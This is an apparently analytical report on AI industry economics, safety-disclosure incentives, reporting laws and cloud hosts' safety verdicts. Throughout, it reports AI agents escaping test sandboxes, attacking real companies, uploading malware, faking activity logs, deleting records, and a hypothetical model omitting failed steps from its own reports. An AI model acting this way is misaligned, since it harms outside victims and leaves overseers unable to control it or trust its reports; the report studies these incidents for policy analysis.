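Once the benefit to consumers from the product is included, the best target in this example is about 6% higher than the deployers' own, so they don't necessarily invest too much for everyone else. This measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy shows that including it can move the best level either way, partly because producing less also reduces accidents.

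### Reading the model as a merger

In Tsoy's benchmark for the industry's best outcome, the provider and all the deployers coordinate their investments and fees to maximize total profit. An integrated firm could also set prices for all the products together, so it is only an inference that it would choose the same outcome.

If the inference is right, integration has mixed effects in the model. Suppose the competing deployers in the example above each aimed for the equivalent of 200 of their own examples. A single owner of the provider and all four deployers would quadruple the provider's investment, from 2,500 examples to 10,000. It would also lower the total target from 200 to about 141, because its deployers would no longer compete with each other for customers. The products would be less safe despite the provider's larger investment, and the accident costs that training data can reduce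 would rise by about 41% per unit of output.

Real integrated firms don't own all the deployers. Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with many others, including some built on their own models. Tsoy's calculation gives a more encouraging result when extended to a provider that owns one of the four deployers. The provider keeps the whole saving on its own product and half the saving on the other three, so its investment rises from 25% to about 39% of the industry's best level, while the deployers still compete. This extension is rough, but it suggests that integration is more likely to help when the firm still has to win customers from rivals.

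*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion about competition. When policy pushes two deployers to compete harder on quality, consumers always benefit and the provider earns more, but the deployers earn less. Deployers may therefore have a financial reason to welcome a merger that could harm their customers.

Besides excluding catastrophic risk, Tsoy's model has no release date, so it omits the sales a firm loses when safety work delays a release. In the model, deployers can also make up for a careless provider by training the AI system further. They can't do that if the fault is in the provider's own data center, as it was when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments.

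### Integration and the freedom to switch models

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a merger between a developer and a deployer using a two-period model. In the first period, the deployer adapts the developer's AI model for its users and learns how to work with it. In the second, a rival developer offers an alternative, which may be cheaper to adapt because the first developer has published useful information and tools.

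A merger removes the license fee between the two firms, which makes adapting the AI model more profitable. But in the main version of the economic model, it also ties the deployer to its owner's AI model. With illustrative numbers and no learning from experience, the merger doubles the effort put into adaptation in the first period, but second-period effort is less than half what it would be if the deployer could switch. The merger raises the two firms' combined profit, consumers' benefits and overall welfare if experience with the first AI model is valuable enough, but can lower all three otherwise.

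Xu and colleagues don't model safety, so these results apply to it only by analogy. Adaptation does involve some of the same work as safety, such as checking how a model behaves and adjusting it to a task. A similar choice also arises after a safety finding, because an independent deployer that discovers a serious fault can switch suppliers or threaten to. A deployer inside an integrated firm may get the fault repaired sooner, but it is less likely to have that option.

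In an extension, the merged firm can use the rival's model for some of its operations, and welfare is higher than when it can't. This setup is closer to how the large hosts work, since they already sell other developers' models alongside their own. But it matters whether they use those models in their own operations, not only whether they list them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a rare example of a frontier developer accepting a major setback to fix a problem. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered this on July 20. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest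 models intended for release. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Unlike the cost of Firm A's one-time repair, much of this cost will recur for as long as OpenAI trains powerful models.

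The repair was incomplete. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to send queries to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

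A firm deciding whether to pay for a repair should therefore allow for the chance that it won't work. That chance makes the repair less attractive (see the third row of the table for Firm A). But the firm also learns more about its risk of an accident when a repair fails. After a second escape in about two months, OpenAI could hardly consider another one unlikely, and a higher estimate of the risk makes the next repair easier to justify.

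The first pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a problem that nobody else knew of, because the attack on Hugging Face had already caused harm outside the company. The September pause is better evidence, because OpenAI stopped its most valuable work over a much smaller matter, a few queries to a chatbot. But even then, OpenAI was under close observation. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the research firm Transluce had reported a few days earlier that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

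The pauses also can't show whether integration helps. OpenAI rents its computers, so it is closer to the developer-only version of Firm A than to the integrated one. So is Anthropic, yet in August it made the opposite choice. It argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were preparing to go public. Two firms with similar roles and financial pressures can evidently make different decisions, perhaps because one has just had an accident or because they estimate the danger differently.

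In one respect, a training pause might be cheaper for an integrated firm than for a developer that rents its computers. The integrated firm could rent out its idle computers, as SpaceX already does with capacity that could train Grok. The other developer may have to pay for reserved computers that it isn't using. No integrated firm has announced a comparable pause, so this advantage remains theoretical.

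### Profiting from a model without releasing it

The calculation assumes that Firm A earns nothing from the model until it goes on sale. But developers can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

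A firm that can profit from using a model in-house may have less reason to rush its release. If Firm A used the computers set aside for customers to speed up its own research, and that research was worth $10 million a week, it would recover $60 million of the cost of waiting. As an integrated firm, it would then gain from the repair if it bore at least 44% of the harm, rather than 56%.

A firm that earns enough from using a model internally may also have less reason to repair a fault in it. The firm could leave the fault in place indefinitely and never face customers' questions about it. Holding back a release protects customers, but it fixes the problem only if the model is also safe where it is running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, and the harm still reached another company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

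OpenAI recognized part of this danger in its rules well before the escapes. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Below that level, the rules mostly concern deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other activity in which models used tools.

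Outside testing often comes late as well. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks. It examined when external testing takes place relative to internal use. Only OpenAI disclosed this, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

Internal use does reveal faults, though. OpenAI described returning a model built for long tasks to internal use after adding a new monitoring system. It first replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model had logged in to other running computing jobs without a good reason and had tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees.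 A firm that uses its own model heavily is exposed to such faults, so it bears a larger share of the harm from everyday problems, but it has less to lose from faults that mainly endanger outsiders.

### Do integrated firms get worse safety grades?

If integration had a large effect on safety, the effect might show up in comparisons between firms. The Future of Life Institute's index allows such a comparison because it grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts gave the grades, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Five of the nine companies are on the map in the previous section.

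| Company | Roles on the map | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Developer, contractor, evaluator | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Developer, contractor, evaluator | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | All four, through Google | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | Mainly developer and evaluator | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
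| xAI | All four, through SpaceX | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |

The two integrated firms score lower, averaging 1.33 against 2.09 for the other three, but the gap comes largely from xAI. Google scores well above Meta and matches the two leaders on risk assessment. Two companies picked at random from these five would rank third and fifth, or lower, two times in ten, which is far too often to rule out chance.

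The index doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, so half of the four-role firms are missing. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that both trains models and rents out computers, scored 0.87. Two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek, scored 0.88 and 0.47.

Even a clear pattern among so few companies could have other explanations, because the companies also differ in their leaders, their age, the laws they face and how much they publish. For example, xAI did not answer the institute's survey this time, and secrecy alone can lower a grade because the experts rely mostly on public evidence. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions, and it merged with SpaceX in between. But it already had its own data centers and a Pentagon award before the merger, so the merger changed its owner more than its roles.

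Another weakness is that the grades are based on published policies, testing programs and whistleblower protections, while Firm A has to decide whether to repair a particular fault. A firm could have an excellent framework and still leave that fault unrepaired. The Future of Life Institute also says it can't independently verify the companies' claims. Better evidence, which no company publishes, would be the number of serious problems each firm found, how long it took to repair them, and how those figures changed when it gained or lost a role.

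The index does identify competition as a pressure on both kinds of firm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A delay costs more when rivals keep selling, so every firm has a reason to wait for the others to pause first. Splitting up the integrated firms would remove some of Firm A's extra costs, but it would not remove this competitive pressure.

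## Does the firm gain from reporting the problem?

Firm A could repair its model without disclosing the fault. Whether it gains from disclosure depends largely on what outsiders would believe if it stayed silent. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods.

### Why silence can look like bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argued that a seller who knows a product's quality will usually reveal it, even if it is fairly poor. Suppose an AI model could be worth anything from $0 to $100 a month to a customer, with every value equally likely, and its developer knows the value and can prove it. If every developer stayed silent, customers would pay the average, $50. Developers with models worth more than $50 would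 therefore publish their results. Customers would conclude that the remaining models were worth less than $50 and offer $25 for them, so developers with models worth more than $25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the developer with the worst model has no reason to publish.

It works only if disclosure costs the developer little, customers can check what it discloses, and they know that it has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped the last condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, a firm can prove what it found but can't prove that it has nothing to disclose. Suppose only half of the developers in the example have tested their models. Customers can't tell a developer that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested, so they pay both the same price, about $41. Any developer whose test shows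 a value below that does better by saying nothing. If 90% of developers had tested, the cutoff would fall to about $24, so fewer would gain by hiding their results, but those with the worst results still would.

Firm A's position is closer to Dye's model. Its customers probably know that it tests its models, but they don't know that one tester compared the model's summaries with its logs. A published list of the tests a firm has run would let them ask about any missing result.

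### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring disclosure by law can discourage testing, because firms can avoid bad news by not looking for it, as Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Suppose a test costs $5 million and is equally likely to produce a good result, which would add $30 million in sales, or a bad one, which would lose $30 million if made public. A firm that may hide a bad result expects to gain $10 million from testing. A firm that must publish either result expects to lose $5 million, so it skips the test.

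Polinsky and Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, but that firms gather more information when they are free to stay silent, so either rule could be better overall. The choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm their products do, but Firm A doesn't bear all of it.

The example also leaves out the main reason to test, which is to avoid accidents. Firm A's test revealed a risk that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, so it had good reason to run the test regardless of the disclosure rules. The drawback is more serious for searches that mainly protect other people, such as checking old logs for harm a model did to people who never complained. Lawmakers can reduce this drawback by requiring firms to search as well as disclose.

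### One finding, four audiences

Firm A's finding would matter to its cloud customers, its military customer, regulators and investors. These groups differ in how much they can work out for themselves.

Cloud customers run the model, so some may notice when its summary of a task omits a failed step, but they can't tell whether Firm A already knew about the problem. A large customer can ask before signing whether the firm has ever found the model misreporting its own work, and a refusal to answer would reveal far more than the firm's silence when no one has asked.

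A military buyer can require test results in its contract, which makes a missing result easy to notice. But it can also keep what it learns secret. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A firm could report fully to the government without informing anyone else.

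Regulators can demand information, so they rely less on guessing what a firm's silence means. But their powers usually cover only the incidents that a law defines, and if the duty to report begins when the firm discovers an incident, Polinsky and Shavell's drawback applies. Investors mainly want to know what a problem will cost. They already assume that every frontier developer finds faults, so they learn very little from a firm's silence about a particular fault. US securities law also doesn't generally require a company to announce bad news as soon as it learns of it.

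These audiences overlap and talk to each other. Once Firm A tells its cloud customers, it has in practice told the other three groups, so a public report exposes it to the combined reaction of all four. A developer that only sold models would have fewer relationships at risk. But an integrated firm may be more likely to get caught hiding a problem, because more outsiders use and examine its model. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

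### Working the sums for Firm A

Suppose Firm A bears half the harm from an accident, or $250 million of the expected $500 million. If it reports the fault, it has to make the $280 million repair and also loses $50 million in customers, for a total of $330 million. If it says nothing and releases the model as it is, it faces the $250 million plus the chance of exposure, *q*, times the penalty, *P*. Reporting is therefore cheaper only when

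*q* × *P* > $80 million

The penalty would have to exceed $320 million if the chance of exposure is 25%, or $800 million if it is 10%. The penalty includes everything exposure would cost the firm, such as fines, lawsuits and customers lost because of the concealment.

Firm A could also repair the fault quietly. That might lower the chance of exposure to, say, 10%, because customers could no longer run into the fault, although people could still learn of it from logs or former employees. The table shows what each choice would cost Firm A, in millions of dollars, at three sizes of penalty.

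| Choice | Penalty of $100 million | Penalty of $320 million | Penalty of $600 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release unrepaired, say nothing | **275** | 330 | 400 |
| Repair quietly | 290 | **312** | 340 |
| Report and repair | 330 | 330 | **330** |

With these numbers, any penalty between $200 million and $500 million leads the firm to repair the fault but not report it. A regulator who saw only that products were getting safer might wrongly believe that firms were being candid.

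If Firm A were only a developer, the repair would cost it $180 million, so it would make the repair even with no penalty. But if reporting would lose it $50 million in customers, it would prefer reporting to a quiet repair only if the penalty exceeded $500 million. In this example, then, integration doesn't directly affect the choice between a quiet repair and a report. It would if reporting also lost customers for the firm's other businesses. Every extra $10 million lost that way raises the penalty needed by $100 million.

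If Firm A could report the fault to a regulator confidentially, without losing customers, a penalty above $120 million would be enough to make reporting its cheapest choice. But customers would still not know about the fault, and the regulator would need the power to require a repair.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main US law in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models sold there.

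| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| What to report | "Critical safety incidents" | Nearly the same incidents | "Serious incidents" and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
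| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the firm knows or has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to law enforcement or a public safety agency | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

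The New York entries come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A voluntary EU code of practice suggests more precise deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property.

The state fines are far smaller than the other amounts in Firm A's calculation. Even if exposure were certain, a $1 million fine would be only one-eightieth of the $80 million that Firm A saves by staying silent. The EU maximum could be large enough, since 3% of revenue exceeds $320 million for any firm with annual revenue above about $10.7 billion. SpaceX's revenue exceeded that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If regulators count the whole company's revenue, buying a cloud or rocket business raises the maximum fine for a fault in a model. This is one of the few ways in which the law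 gives an integrated firm a stronger incentive to report.

The narrow definitions matter more than the fines. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident means one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk," which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, and arise from help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a model evading control
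- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Unless Firm A concluded that its model was omitting failed steps in order to defeat monitoring, the finding would probably fall outside all four categories, and the firm would not be fined for keeping quiet. It would still have to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and publish other summaries when it released the model. It also couldn't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

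The law did not provide a warning in the first real test of its definition. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from California's emergency services office said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some of the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The state attorney general has since announced an investigation. New York's law may not do much better, because amendments brought it into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

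The EU's definition is broader. It includes death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. It still requires harm, so Firm A's finding would not qualify before an accident.

California keeps incident reports out of public records, which should make firms less afraid to file them. From 2027 the emergency services office will publish only anonymized, combined information, so a cloud customer may never learn which company reported what. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a defense contractor might avoid a reporting duty that a purely commercial developer would have.

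### Employees who report instead

A firm's staff can raise the chance of exposure if the law protects them. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The state's general whistleblower law lets any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken SB 53 report it to the government.

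LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows that the law has wide gaps. The law does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire for safety testing, or outside evaluation companies. An employee who sees a danger that breaks no law must judge whether it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, which is very hard to estimate for a new kind of fault. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. A dismissed employee can sue for more, and the company then has to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway, but suing is hard for someone who has just lost a job.

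The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general whistleblower law provides some protection and is in some ways stronger than California's. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and dangers that break no law, including serious harm to a single person. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also covers contractors, suppliers' staff and a whistleblower's relatives at work, but it may not help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

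Going to an outside authority would therefore be legally risky for Firm A's tester in California. The tester could argue that the fault poses a catastrophic risk, given the $5 billion of possible harm. But the accident would also have to happen in one of the ways the law lists, and a model that reports its own work inaccurately doesn't clearly fit any of them.

### The test break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from several developers broke into real companies during security tests. No law appears to have required the developers to disclose the break-ins, so these cases are a useful test of the theory of voluntary disclosure.

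The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside evaluator, Irregular, ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access but did. Some models used that access to attack real systems. In the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents broke out through an unknown software flaw.

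After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the search on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three affected organizations on July 27 and published an account on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents before the search, and nor had the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

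The account was detailed, but Anthropic withheld the victims' names and most of the transcripts, saying it wanted to protect the organizations. It also left out things it did not yet know or had misjudged. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also disclosed that one model had deleted records at a company it broke into, which it had not mentioned in its July post. Anthropic had earlier described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it now said that the models had behaved recklessly and reasoned in a biased way. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The first interpretation was more favorable to a firm that sells Claude, though haste could explain the mistake equally well.

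On August 5, in response to the press, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company. The Information had reported the story first, according to *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular." NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Meta did not name the victim, but told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. An August letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cited the Meta case and called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

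Google waited longest to disclose the problem. Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it had found in public repositories. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Irregular had not known of the problem until Anthropic's search, so that search probably led to the discovery of Google's break-ins too. Google contacted the affected companies but told the public nothing until September 18, after The Wall Street Journal approached it. It then said that the break-ins had not warranted public disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google named neither the companies nor the version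 of Gemini involved.

These events fit Dye's account better than Grossman's and Milgrom's. Before July, outsiders had no reason to think that any developer had such an incident to hide, so a developer lost nothing by staying silent. The announcements from OpenAI and then Anthropic each made them more suspicious. On August 6, after Meta's admission, Willison joked that Google needed to catch up. Despite this suspicion, Google stayed silent for another six weeks, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found a break-in or had none to report.

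### What the break-ins show about integration

Google, the only one of these three firms that holds all four roles, kept quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, while Anthropic went public a week after starting its search. This would be consistent with integrated firms being worse at reporting, but Meta, which is mainly a developer and evaluator, also spoke only after journalists had the story. Meta and Google may differ mostly in how quickly the press found out.

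Outsiders also revealed cases at OpenAI, which is not an integrated firm either. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package repository, in May. Anthropic also left important details out of a later disclosure. In October, it described some unauthorized activity by its agents without naming the websites involved, and The New York Times then reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

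Google might have behaved differently for other reasons. It says its incidents were milder than the worst of Anthropic's. An announcement from Google would also have come later, so it would have taught other developers less about the danger. No public evidence shows that anyone in Google's cloud or defense business influenced the decision, or even knew about it.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models but doesn't sell them. Between July 25 and 28, agents in its tests took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. Its August 4 report included the embarrassing fact that it had deliberately given the agents internet access. We would expect this openness from an evaluator with no sales to protect. But the incident was likely to come out anyway, because in the most serious case a member of the public had already warned that an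 agent's code contained malware.

These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether integration makes a firm less candid, but more about whether outsiders would discover a problem. The victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Google learned of the Gemini break-ins through a warning from an outside company that worked for several of Google's competitors. If Google had run the same exercise entirely in-house, on its own servers, there would have been no such company to warn it or to know that it had stayed silent.

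## Can the cloud host's verdict on a model be trusted?

A cloud host that resells other developers' models may find faults in them, and it can warn customers even if the developer doesn't. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all test and sell other developers' models. But each also trains its own models and owns part of at least one other developer, so it judges products that earn it money or compete with its own.

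### Why a host might be lenient, harsh or silent

A cloud host earns money from the models in its catalog, and a wide choice attracts customers. Tom's Hardware describes Microsoft's aim as an "AI supermarket" stocking every vendor's models. Customers may go to another host if a popular model is missing, so the host has a reason to be lenient when it evaluates one.

If the model competes with the host's own, or with one from a company the host partly owns, a harsh verdict could push customers toward a product that earns the host more. Microsoft has reasons to judge Grok both leniently and harshly, because it earns money from selling Grok but also owns part of OpenAI, which competes with xAI.

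A host can also say nothing about its own models. This bias is the hardest to notice, because a customer browsing the catalog sees at most that a paragraph is missing.

On the other hand, a host has reason to judge models carefully, because customers are likely to blame it when one misbehaves. Microsoft sells some models directly, under its own terms and with its own support, so a business whose chatbot insults people will probably complain to Microsoft first. A host can also run the same tests on dozens of models, and its staff may be less inclined to favor the ones they didn't build, which are most of them. It may also lose little revenue by reporting a poor result for Grok, if customers who are put off choose another model from the same catalog.

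### How Microsoft judged Grok

Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, summarized The Verge's reporting from inside Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rushed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 into the catalog early in 2025, then pushed to have Grok 3 ready for a conference in May. Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4, which xAI introduced in July, days after the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft spent the month red teaming the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses. An unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly." Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a few customers instead of a full launch.

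In September 2025 Microsoft made Grok 4 more widely available. Microsoft's catalog entry, *Grok 4* (2025), described the model as "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. It was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft advised customers to add safety instructions and a content filter, and to run their own tests. Its launch announcement left out the bad results, but praised Grok 4's "exceptional performance" and mentioned a month of joint work with xAI on responsible design.

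Grok 4 became generally available in Microsoft Foundry in February 2026. On the same day, Microsoft announced a newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast, and warned that it might carry more risk than other models on the platform (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). Microsoft had added a safety prompt to the newer version that customers couldn't turn off.

Microsoft was even blunter about Grok 4.20. Its catalog entry, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, reports that Microsoft's tests found the model "less safe than other models" the company had evaluated and sold directly. The risks included hateful, sexual and violent content, content glorifying self-harm, and a significantly higher rate of successful jailbreaks. Microsoft now required customers to use safety instructions and its content filter, but warned that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks." The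 model was still on general sale. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* gives a nearly identical verdict on the next version, which was in preview.

The description in Microsoft's *grok-4.6*, which covers a later preview, has no such comparison. The model may have improved, Microsoft may not have finished testing it, or the results may appear elsewhere in the listing.

Microsoft did better at reporting the problem than at fixing it. Few companies tell customers that a product they sell is worse than the alternatives. But as a reseller, Microsoft could only add prompts and filters, which it said were not enough, and it chose to keep selling the model. The warning might also protect Microsoft, since customers told to run their own tests will find it harder to blame the host.

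The verdict seems credible because it could cost Microsoft sales of Grok and is broadly consistent with the Future of Life Institute's failing grade for xAI's policies and practices. However, Microsoft's tests mostly concerned offensive content and jailbreaks. They would not necessarily reveal that a model leaves failed steps out of its reports, as Firm A's does.

### Does Microsoft judge OpenAI's models and its own as bluntly?

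Microsoft has published a favorable test result for at least one OpenAI model. When GPT-5 went on sale in August 2025, Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, said the company's red team had found "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model." This compares GPT-5 only with OpenAI's other models, so a customer choosing between GPT-5 and Grok would learn little from it.

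Microsoft's later listings contain less safety evidence. The safety section of its *OpenAI gpt-5.1* (2025) repeats OpenAI's own jailbreak scores for two older models, 22 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 84 for o1-preview, but gives no result for GPT-5.1. In September 2026, Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced general sales of OpenAI's next flagship. The announcement repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date and noted that OpenAI planned to publish the supporting evaluations. Microsoft warned that misleading content on a screen could influence the model, but gave no test results of its own. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face six weeks before the announcement.

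Microsoft's catalog listings for its own models also give little safety information. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), the entry for its image generator, has detailed scores for image quality, but its "Safety evaluations" section reads "The provider has not supplied this information," even though the provider is Microsoft. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the entry for its reasoning model, lists uses that Microsoft has not evaluated, such as agents that act on untrusted content without human oversight. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* refers readers to a technical paper for detailed safety evaluations, so a buyer has to look beyond the catalog for them.

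Microsoft issues no verdict on most of the models in its catalog. It reviews the ones it sells directly, but the great majority of the more than 1,900 models come from "partners and community," who typically validate their own. This group includes the Claude models from Anthropic, a company in which Microsoft owns shares. The lack of a warning about Claude therefore doesn't mean that Claude passed Microsoft's tests.

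| Model | Microsoft's interest | Microsoft's safety verdict at the point of sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | Earns money from sales; part-owner of a competitor | Less safe than other models it sells directly |
| GPT-5 | Part-owner of the developer | Among the safest of OpenAI's models |
| GPT-5.1 | Part-owner of the developer | None; repeats OpenAI's scores for older models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Part-owner of the developer | None; repeats OpenAI's description |
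| MAI-Image-2 | Its own model | None |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Its own model | No comparison; lists unsuitable uses |
| Claude models | Shareholder in the developer | Typically leaves validation to the developer |

Even an impartial host would warn customers only about Grok if Grok really is the least safe of the models that Microsoft sells directly, so what looks like favoritism may have an innocent explanation. Microsoft also provides benchmark charts that compare models and a general transparency note on the OpenAI models it sells. To show bias, someone would have to find an OpenAI or Microsoft model that did about as badly as Grok and carried no warning. Outsiders could look for one by running the same jailbreak tests on every model in the catalog.

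For now, a host's criticism of a model it sells deserves more weight than its praise for a partner's model, especially if the host has no competing product. A host's silence about a model is very weak evidence for or against it.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft once shared responsibility for safety reviews with OpenAI. It told the British government in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the firms' joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed sufficiently capable models before their first release. The firms had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them on several models, including GPT-4.

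Microsoft tried GPT-4 on the public in India in 2022 without the board's approval, according to an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine without users' knowledge, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. A Microsoft spokesperson first told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, but the company later confirmed that it was. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the board rests on the magazine's interviews and documents.

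It is unclear whether the test harmed anyone. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered a disturbing version of the chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. But Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models," so those users may not have been talking to GPT-4.

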